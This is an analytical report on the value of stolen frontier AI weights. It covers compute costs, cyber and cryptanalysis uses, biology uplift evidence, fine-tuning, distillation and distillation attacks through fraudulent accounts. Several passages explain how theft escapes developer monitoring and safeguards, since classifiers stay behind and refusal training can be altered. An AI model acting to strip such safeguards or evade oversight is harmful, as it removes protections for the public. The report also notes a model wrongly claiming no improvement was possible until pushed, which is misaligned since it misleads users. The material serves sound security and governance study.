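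Huawei's chips ran DeepSeek V4 well from the first day. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei declared its whole range of large Ascend machines "fully adapted" within hours of the release. Several other Chinese chipmakers had their chips ready the same day, according to TrendForce, whereas chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically lagged by months. But DeepSeek had done much of the work beforehand. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* cites a social media account linked to Chinese state television as saying that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter article on V4, puts V4's delay at almost three months and adds that most other Chinese labs cannot spare that much time.

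OpenAI and Anthropic will not design their models for Huawei's Ascend chips or help anyone adapt them. A thief using those chips would be in much the same position as AMD's engineers in April 2026, but without a published description of the model like the one DeepSeek provided. Stolen serving code would help less than a thief might expect, because it may be written for other chips. Anthropic, for example, runs many of its models on Google's chips.

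The paper by Zuo and colleagues, which has 46 authors, gives some idea of the work involved. The team split the machine into separate pools of chips for reading prompts, writing answers and storing the cache, spread each layer's experts over 320 processors with one expert on each, and wrote new kernels for the communication between them. They also had to convert R1's weights, because the Ascend 910 cannot directly use the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trained the model. Huawei could now reuse much of this work. A reasonable guess is that a capable team would need a few weeks to get a stolen model of fairly ordinary design running well on Nvidia chips, and a few months on Ascend. An unusual design would take longer. The work takes engineers' time more than chips, and they only have to do it once per model.

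Chinese chips are also better suited to running models than to training them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that matching one of Nvidia's latest chips takes three to five Huawei Ascend chips for inference, but eight to ten for training. Training depends more on raw arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster, while inference depends more on memory, in which Huawei is closer to Nvidia. A state that relies on these chips can therefore avoid training, the job they do less well, by stealing a finished model. The memory requirement is a small obstacle, since about 63 Ascend 910C chips, with 128 GB each, could hold the example model.

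China already has chip fleets large enough to run a stolen frontier model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that such a fleet could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day running V4-Pro, counting both input and output. With a model five times as large, it might process 600 billion to 1 trillion. DeepSeek probably needs most of this capacity for its own customers, but the Chinese government could presumably ask it to free some up.

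Someone who wants the stolen model to work as an agent also has to rebuild its tools. Lambert's example in Interconnects is Claude Code, which many people use to write software with Claude. A thief could instead connect the model to similar open-source tools. These might work less well than the ones its developer trained it to use, but Anthropic's customers already have Claude Code on their computers, so its general design is not much of a secret.

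### Ord's case against the value of weights

Each token takes the same amount of computing power whatever the model uses it for, but developers increasingly get better answers by having a model write more tokens before it replies. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely used model to do this, and its results on a difficult mathematics test kept improving as it used more computing power per question. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this extra reasoning makes stolen weights less valuable, because the thief has to supply the computing power for it.

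Ord uses a rule of thumb to compare compute spent in training with compute spent on each answer. It counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The factor of 0.7 comes from earlier studies, in which ten times as much inference often improved results as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. By this rule, a hundredfold increase in run-time reasoning (two orders of magnitude) adds 1.4 effective orders of magnitude, equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training.

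In Ord's main case, pre-training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while developers increase run-time reasoning a hundredfold. Stealing the weights then saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year. The thief still pays a hundred times as much for every answer. With the example model, a 1,000-token answer costs about a cent and a 100,000-token answer about 93 cents. A fleet of 100 chips could produce just over a million short answers a day, or about 11,000 long ones.

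The argument depends on how much the thief wants to use the model. A fleet of 80,000 chips running inference would take about three months to use as much chip time as the example model's training run, while a fleet of 100 chips would take 190 years. Ord accepts that the amount of use matters, noting that someone with only one question could let the model write trillions of tokens before inference used nearly as much compute as training. A thief with few chips can therefore match the developer's best answers on a few problems, but not for millions of users.

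Run-time reasoning also helps some tasks more than others. Ord expects it to help most where people can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time to find it. Beyond some point, adding more compute can stop helping. The 0.7 figure is an average over such cases, and Ord warns against relying on it too much.

### How the argument has held up

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 25 times outside estimates for GPT-4 of around 2 × 10^25. If all of Grok 4's training compute had been pre-training, then by Ord's rule the increase would be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in run-time reasoning, and the thief would get that benefit without doing the training. But a good part of the total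 was reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on problems and the developer rewards its successes, and Ord's rule does not cover that stage.

Some very capable models have also needed much less compute. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, took only about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, roughly as much as GPT-4. The estimate assumes 35 trillion training tokens, a figure borrowed from another company's model. If the estimate is about right, someone who stole a model like K3 would avoid less computing than the model's abilities suggest, and would gain more from the skill that went into its design.

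The cost of running models has fallen too, which weakens Ord's argument that a thief would have to pay heavily for reasoning. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A thief gets only part of this benefit, because much of the fall comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and the stolen model stays the same size. Faster chips and better serving software do help the thief. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier, which is a better guide to the savings on a stolen model. At that rate, offsetting the hundredfold increase in Ord's example would take nearly eight years.

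Renting chips may also become more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies with long-term chip contracts can cope with a shortage better than a thief who rents by the hour.

Ord discusses at length the most serious problem for his argument. Developers also use reasoning during training, and its benefits then end up in the weights. A developer lets a model reason for a long time, keeps the good answers, and trains the model to give them with less reasoning. The improved model can then reason its way to even better answers, and the developer repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. At each stage it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves before each turn, and then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen.

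After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. It still reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it played its network's top move without any search. Someone who stole the network would therefore have had a professional-strength player that needed almost no compute. To gain the other 2,100 points, they would have needed enough compute to run the search during play.

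Language models now seem to benefit in a similar way. Cunningham writes that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating possible answers, and much less into adjusting the weights. DeepSeek's July 2026 version of V4-Flash had the same design and size as the April preview but more of this later training. According to DeepSeek, it substantially outperformed the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests. Someone who stole the newer version would get that improvement without using more computing power per token, although the model might write more tokens for each task.

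Anthropic's spending gives some idea of how a leading developer divides its compute. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of the company's projections. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Inference for customers has therefore remained the smaller part of Anthropic's compute spending, and its share appears to have fallen from about 40% to under a third.

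A thief does not save the whole research budget, however. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that much of that budget pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Cunningham suggests that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's total. If that held for Anthropic in 2025, its final training runs cost about $800 million, less than a third of what it spent on inference. This supports Ord's view that running a stolen model on a commercial scale would cost more than the thief saved on the training run, although the thief would also benefit from some of the experiments and synthetic data behind the model. A thief would have needed up to $3 billion of compute to serve as many customers as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, at the same cost.

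## What can be done with only a few copies of the model?

At 10% utilisation, the hundred-chip cluster generates about a billion tokens a day. That is plenty for some of the most worrying uses of a frontier model and far too little for others. The difference depends mostly on whether the thief needs a single success, such as finding one serious flaw in a widely used program, or gains a little from every token, as a company does when it serves customers.

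### How many tokens different uses take

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how many tokens AI agents need for 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, and compared this with how long the tasks take skilled people. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but at these rates the hundred-chip cluster could do perhaps a few hundred hour-long tasks a day, or one week-long task every few days.

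The cluster could probably do somewhat more than these counts suggest, because many of the tokens take little computation to process. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, yet the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the prices OpenAI and Anthropic charge, $60 buys only a few million output tokens, so most of the 50 million were probably text the model was rereading, such as its own earlier notes. The KV cache greatly reduces the computation needed for rereading.

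The table ranks some uses by the inference they need. The figures for flaws and cryptography come from measured cases described below, and the rest are estimates based on round numbers. The estimates assume that 50 million people each produce or request 5,000 tokens a day, that each office worker's agent writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, and that the chips read about three times as fast as they write.

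| Use | Inference needed | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 long attempts at one hard technical question | 10 million tokens | 100 chips for an hour |
| Searching one operating system for flaws | About 200 million tokens | 100 chips for less than a day |
| Reading a million stolen pages once | 700 million tokens | 100 chips for about five hours |
| A new research result in cryptography | About 1 billion tokens | 100 chips for one to four days |
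| Reading everything 50 million people write | 250 billion tokens a day | 8,000 chips, permanently |
| A chatbot for 50 million people | 250 billion tokens a day | 23,000 chips, permanently |
| An agent for each of 10 million office workers | 43 trillion tokens a day | 4 million chips, permanently |

A criminal group could do anything in the first four rows. Russia might barely manage the fifth, and China could not manage the last even if it pooled all its companies' chips.

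Surveillance could go at either end of the table, depending on how many people are watched. A government that wanted to watch 10,000 dissidents would need to process only 50 million tokens a day, less than 2% of what the hundred-chip cluster can handle. To watch everybody, it could have a small open-weight model sort the messages and send the stolen model only the few that looked interesting. The stolen model would then need far fewer than 8,000 chips, but it would also do less of the work.

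### Searches that need one success

The best-measured case is an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of usage. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK should have taken 2^64 steps. The new attack takes 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to give the intended security.

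At $10,000 a day, $100,000 would rent the hundred-chip cluster for ten days. But $100,000 is what a customer would pay, not what it costs to run the model. A second result from the same work allows a better estimate, because Anthropic counted the output tokens. For roughly the same sum and about a billion tokens, Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. If Mythos is about the size of the example model, the cluster could generate a billion tokens in just under a day with 440 conversations running at once, or in four days with 100. The rent would be between about $9,000 and $40,000. With only ten agents, it would take 24 days and cost $240,000, more than a customer would have paid. Anthropic gives no token count for HAWK, but it was probably similar, since the bill was.

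Neither result breaks any cryptography in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the AES attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impossible amount of encrypted data. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A thief would have less trouble checking an attack like the one on HAWK, which anyone can test by running it. The user also had to tell the model several times to keep working on AES, because its early answers were that nobody could improve on the existing attacks.

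Software flaws are more immediately useful to an attacker than weaknesses in ciphers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so a thief would have to run the whole search. If tokens cost about as much as in the AES work, $20,000 bought some 200 million of them, which the cluster could generate in 5 to 19 hours. The search also suits the cluster because hundreds of agents can each work on a different file, which keeps the chips busy.

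A flaw is only useful to an attacker who can turn it into a working attack. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic did this with a known flaw in the Linux kernel in under a day and for less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. Some of Anthropic's tests favoured the model. In a test on the Firefox browser, for example, the agents started from known crashes and didn't have to get past the browser's main defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

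More tokens help, though with diminishing returns. In AISI's hacking exercises, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Raising it to 5 billion would take fewer than seven more doublings. On the cluster, a single attempt would then take nearly five days instead of about an hour, and a patient thief with one important target could easily wait that long.

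AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI later reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten on a second network that the first version had failed to take over. Ten attempts use at most a billion tokens, or about a day of the cluster's output. But AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and the simulated company had no staff watching for intruders. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

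### What a stolen copy adds to paid access

A budget of $100,000 buys a lot of tokens from Anthropic. Its newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $40 per million output tokens, so a billion would cost $40,000, plus the input. A thief running 100 conversations at once on rented hardware would pay about the same to generate that many, so stealing the model would save little or no money on a job of this size. For uses that need few tokens, theft makes sense only if the stolen copy will do things that the paid service won't.

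The clearest example is work that the developer refuses to allow. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. A thief who stole Fable would therefore have Mythos too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut blocked biology requests by about 85% in August but kept its bar on risky areas such as virology and toxicology. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's computers, so stealing the weights leaves them behind. The model's training to refuse is part of the weights, but a thief can change those.

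A developer can also see what its customers are doing. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists in five cases where they had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Some of the users belonged to state-backed research groups (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). If these groups had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic could not have detected or blocked their work. Privacy also matters for work that looks harmless. Claude would probably summarise a million pages of diplomatic correspondence without objecting, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to upload stolen secrets to an American company's computers.

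A developer also can't tighten the safeguards on a stolen copy later. METR (2026), an American group that tests AI models, argues that companies can accept some uncertainty about a hosted model because they can tighten its safeguards if a later study shows that it is more dangerous than they thought. METR adds that this doesn't work for a release that nobody can take back. A theft is such a release, because the thief can keep using the model after its developer has withdrawn it.

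Stealing a model adds less where monitoring already fails to stop misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their cyber operations, so these groups evidently get some of what they want without stealing a model. They can also download an open-weight model, which, like a stolen one, has no monitoring.

### Biology and the limits of advice

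Answering a hard question about weapons takes very few tokens, so a shortage of chips would not stop anyone from getting an answer. The best evidence on whether such answers help is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

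Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily have been chance. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. More of them managed to grow cells (69% against 55%), although the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

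The trial is unusually relevant to theft because the companies' safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, were off, so participants had something close to what a thief would have had in mid-2025. Even the heaviest user used only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which the hundred-chip cluster could generate in about two minutes. People who used more tokens were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

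However, the trial was too small to rule out a considerable benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected many more to finish, as had the experts and forecasters they surveyed, who predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. In one respect the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials.

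### How far the 2025 results still hold

Hacking results from mid-2025 are badly out of date. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times in 250 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6, released a couple of months earlier, produced two.

Models' progress in biology has probably helped novices less, because some of the obstacles in the trial had little to do with the models. A better model still can't do the pipetting or detect contamination that the user hasn't photographed. Other obstacles came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants didn't know enough to notice. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes. The trial's result for novices therefore applies only in part to late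 2026, and we can be more confident that it holds for manual skills than for planning and troubleshooting.

It carries over much less to trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and can recognise a bad answer. METR, whose author helped run the trial, stresses that it tested only one kind of threat and calls for pilot studies of experts. Until such studies exist, the main evidence is developers' conclusions from their own tests. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version,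 Mythos 5.1, concludes that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whom a more ambitious project would need.

In biology, a stolen model would therefore be most dangerous in the hands of a group that already has scientists and a laboratory. Such a group is likely to be a state programme or to have state support, and it could easily afford a hundred chips.

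### Where a shortage of chips still protects

Export controls can do little about a cluster of this size, which is far below the new US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. A limit low enough to catch such a thief would also catch many ordinary companies and universities. Chip controls would at most make it slower and somewhat more expensive to search for flaws, attack ciphers, answer weapons questions, analyse a stolen archive or follow a few thousand people.

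A shortage of chips would still limit how many targets a thief could attack at once. At 100 million tokens per attempt, as in AISI's simulation, the cluster could attack about ten networks a day. Attacking 10,000 companies in one day would take over 90,000 chips. The real number might be a good deal lower, since much of the 100 million tokens would be text the model was re-reading, but it would still be far out of reach for a criminal group or North Korea. A chip shortage would therefore hinder mass extortion much more than it would hinder a spy agency with a short list of victims.

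Defenders can use their own chips to look for the same flaws first. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though perhaps not at first. But as of April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. This was largely because people had to check each report and write a fix, and more chips would not have made them much faster. In the meantime, a thief with one cluster could find and exploit some of the same flaws.

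## Can a thief train the stolen model further or build its successor?

A thief could also train the stolen model further or use it to help build another. The kind of further training that needs the least computing takes a couple of hours on 100 chips. Training a larger successor from scratch would take the same chips almost a thousand years, and having the stolen weights does little to shorten that.

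The table gives rough figures for four kinds of training with the example model. A chip-year is one H100 running for a year. As before, the chips run at 40% of their nominal speed in training and 10% when writing text. Developers rarely publish how much training of each kind they do, so the amounts of training in the table are round guesses.

| Kind of training | Assumed amount | Chip-years | Time on 100 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
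|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 100 million tokens | 0.02 | 2 hours | 1 minute |
| Distilling into a model with a tenth of the active parameters | 100 billion tokens | 27 | 100 days | 1 day |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | 1 trillion tokens | 440 | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| Pre-training a successor | Five times the example model's training compute | 95,000 | 950 years | 9.5 years |

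### Adapting the model or shrinking it

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, for instance to improve its Korean or teach it a particular ministry's forms and jargon. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter for each token. That is a millionth of the compute used in the original training run.

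Memory is a bigger obstacle. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store a precise copy of each weight and a record of how it has been changing. For the example model that comes to 128 TB, the memory of 1,600 H100s. But engineers can leave the stolen weights unchanged, since these supply nearly all the ability, and train a small add-on, often less than 1% of the model's size. This takes only somewhat more memory than running the model, so a criminal group that can rent enough chips to run it probably needs only training examples to fine-tune it too.

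Distillation is the main way in which stolen weights can ease a shortage of chips for running models. It helps even a thief who has the original model, because a smaller model needs fewer chips. Suppose the thief downloads an open-weight model with 40 billion active parameters, a tenth as many as the example model, and trains it on 100 billion tokens of the stolen model's answers. Generating the answers takes about 25 chip-years, and training the small model on them takes two. The small model can generate about ten times as many tokens per chip, so the 200,000 agents that needed 80,000 chips would need 8,000.

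The small model will be worse than the original, though. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model. Epoch AI estimates that these examples total about 4 billion tokens, and compares the results on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students; MATH, which has mostly easier problems; and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

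| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest Qwen model saves memory but hardly any arithmetic. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the 32-billion-parameter version takes up about a twentieth of the space and fits on one H100. But unlike R1, it uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs almost as much arithmetic to run. The 14-billion-parameter version saves arithmetic and loses only a few more points. The smallest still gets 84% on MATH, but its 34% on GPQA is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

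Epoch AI calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold for GPQA, and a hundredfold or more for MATH. It finds the difference between the two suspicious, since a company can tune a model to particular tests, and looks for evidence across a broader range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. But distillation was only one part of how its developers made it, so a factor of six is the most that distillation can have saved there. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their full-size versions, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. (On some other tests the mini models do quite a bit worse, particularly where they have to recall facts.)

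From this, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut compute several-fold while keeping most of a model's broad abilities. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept them. The tenfold reduction in the example is probably near the limit of what works, and a thief who tried it would have to accept a noticeably weaker model.

### More reinforcement learning

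A thief would probably use reinforcement learning to improve the stolen model. Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and generates 100,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those trillion tokens takes about 250 chip-years. Adjusting the weights takes up to 190 more, depending on how many of the attempts the thief trains on. Leading developers may do far more reinforcement learning than this. If one used half as much compute for it as for the example model's original training run, it would take 9,500 chip-years, or nearly a year on 10,000 chips.

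Good weights help because a model learns little from problems it always fails. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a stronger starting model solves more of the practice problems and so learns from harder ones. A thief can also use the stolen model to grade the attempts. Any program can check a sum, but some tasks take a very capable model to judge. CNAS gives the example of translating a large codebase into another programming language while keeping every feature.

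The thief would still lack the developer's training environments, which are not in the weights. These are collections of tasks, each with software the model can act in and a way to check whether it succeeded. The stolen model could help to write new ones. According to CNAS, China's industry for supplying such environments and expert-written data is less developed than the American one. Epoch AI expects that labs with little compute will still have to build environments and do the reinforcement learning themselves, however much they distil. The stolen model has also already been through its developer's own reinforcement learning, so the easiest improvements may be gone.

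### Pre-training a successor

Leading developers have increased their training compute about fivefold each year, so a successor one year later might take 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A state with 100,000 chips would need almost a year for the training run, and the leaders would have advanced again by then. China would need about five weeks if it pooled a million chips.

The thief can't directly copy the old weights into a larger network with a different design. Developers normally start training such a network from random weights. A thief could instead keep pre-training the stolen model, or try to enlarge it. The stolen model used 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP and its successor would need 1.2 × 10^27, so the thief would save at most a fifth of the compute, even if all the earlier training counted towards the successor. For a model another year on, the saving would be at most 4%.

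The stolen model could also help train another model by writing new training text and removing junk and errors from existing text. But at the scale of pre-training, even this takes a lot of compute. If the example model read 100 trillion tokens once, at three times the speed it writes, it would use about 8,500 chip-years, nearly half of what its own training run took. A sensible thief would instead have it judge a small sample, then train a tiny model to apply the same judgements to the rest.

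### Training methods are a separate target

A thief who wants to build a successor would gain more from the developer's unpublished methods than from the stolen weights. RAND's 2026 report on protecting these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights, covers ways to design and pre-train a model, improve it afterwards, and run it efficiently. A stolen model is useful immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief later trains. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Someone who had learned of it before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained.

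Research cited by RAND found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, methods six months ahead of the thief's own would help as much as having about 1.7 times the compute. To make up for a tenfold shortage, the methods would have to be about 27 months ahead. These estimates are rough because the average includes both published and secret advances, and because a thief with the leader's methods would also skip some experiments.

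RAND stresses that a thief needs compute, data and good engineers to use a stolen method. A gang with 100 chips would gain a great deal from frontier weights but almost nothing from a pre-training recipe, unless it sold the recipe to a state. China would gain from both. However, engineers apply some methods after pre-training or while running a model. RAND notes that many of these need few resources, so a small team could use them to improve an open-weight model.

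The weights reveal little of these methods apart from the architecture, so a thief would have to steal most of them separately. The methods are also harder to guard than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The 20 experts RAND consulted thought it highly feasible for attackers at all five levels to obtain them through spies or careless colleagues. A company might therefore guard its weights well and still lose the methods for making its next model, or lose its weights but keep the methods. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in San Francisco, took documents rather than weights.

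### Does the thief catch up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using their compute better. It judged proposed advantages by whether they help companies with little compute much more than those with a lot. A new method that makes everybody's training three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

Epoch AI thinks that inventing better methods fails this test. A shortage of chips does push labs to use compute efficiently, and DeepSeek has made some notable efficiency improvements. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and the leading labs have more of it. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's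 language models, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so they give the most benefit to labs that can run the largest ones.

Copying the leaders' ideas works better, but it too mostly helps both sides. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with about half the compute. The team's version scored about 80% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek's R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Someone copying an idea has to work out the details and then do a new training run, which might take three months, while the leaders continue to improve. The leaders can also copy back, especially from companies that publish their models.

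Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu could learn from everything the leaders had published, yet Epoch AI finds that both used much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. DeepSeek's figures suggest the same, though less clearly. The company said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. RAND cites analysts who estimated DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, though the company also used those chips to train other models and serve customers.

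Distillation comes closest to passing the test, because it lets a follower use a model somebody else paid to develop. Epoch AI weakly guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. With all three approaches combined, Epoch AI thinks developers with little compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It admits that the evidence is thin.

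Stolen weights would pass Epoch AI's test if the thief only wanted to match the stolen model, because the thief gains a frontier model and the developer gains nothing. They do much less well on the test if the thief wants to build the next model, because the developer can use the same model as a teacher, grader and source of data, and also has ten times as many chips for experiments and the final run. The thief would match the developer for one generation but still face most of the gap in the next. AI that does the research itself could change this in favor of either side.

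### Learning from a model as a customer

A lab can distil a frontier model without stealing it, by paying for the model's answers or getting them through somebody else's account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. It alleges that they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. The labs mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. Some of their prompts produced answers for their own models to imitate, and others produced tasks for reinforcement learning.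 DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme.

In June, Anthropic reported a larger campaign to two US senators. Operators affiliated with Alibaba allegedly had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

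The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI went further, calling distillation the core of the six companies' strategy for developing AI and saying that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies also said that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot did this within about five weeks, the time between Fable 5's release and K3's in July.

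Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the confusion. These mistakes make the advisory unreliable on which outputs went into which model, but they don't show that the main accusation is wrong, especially as Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

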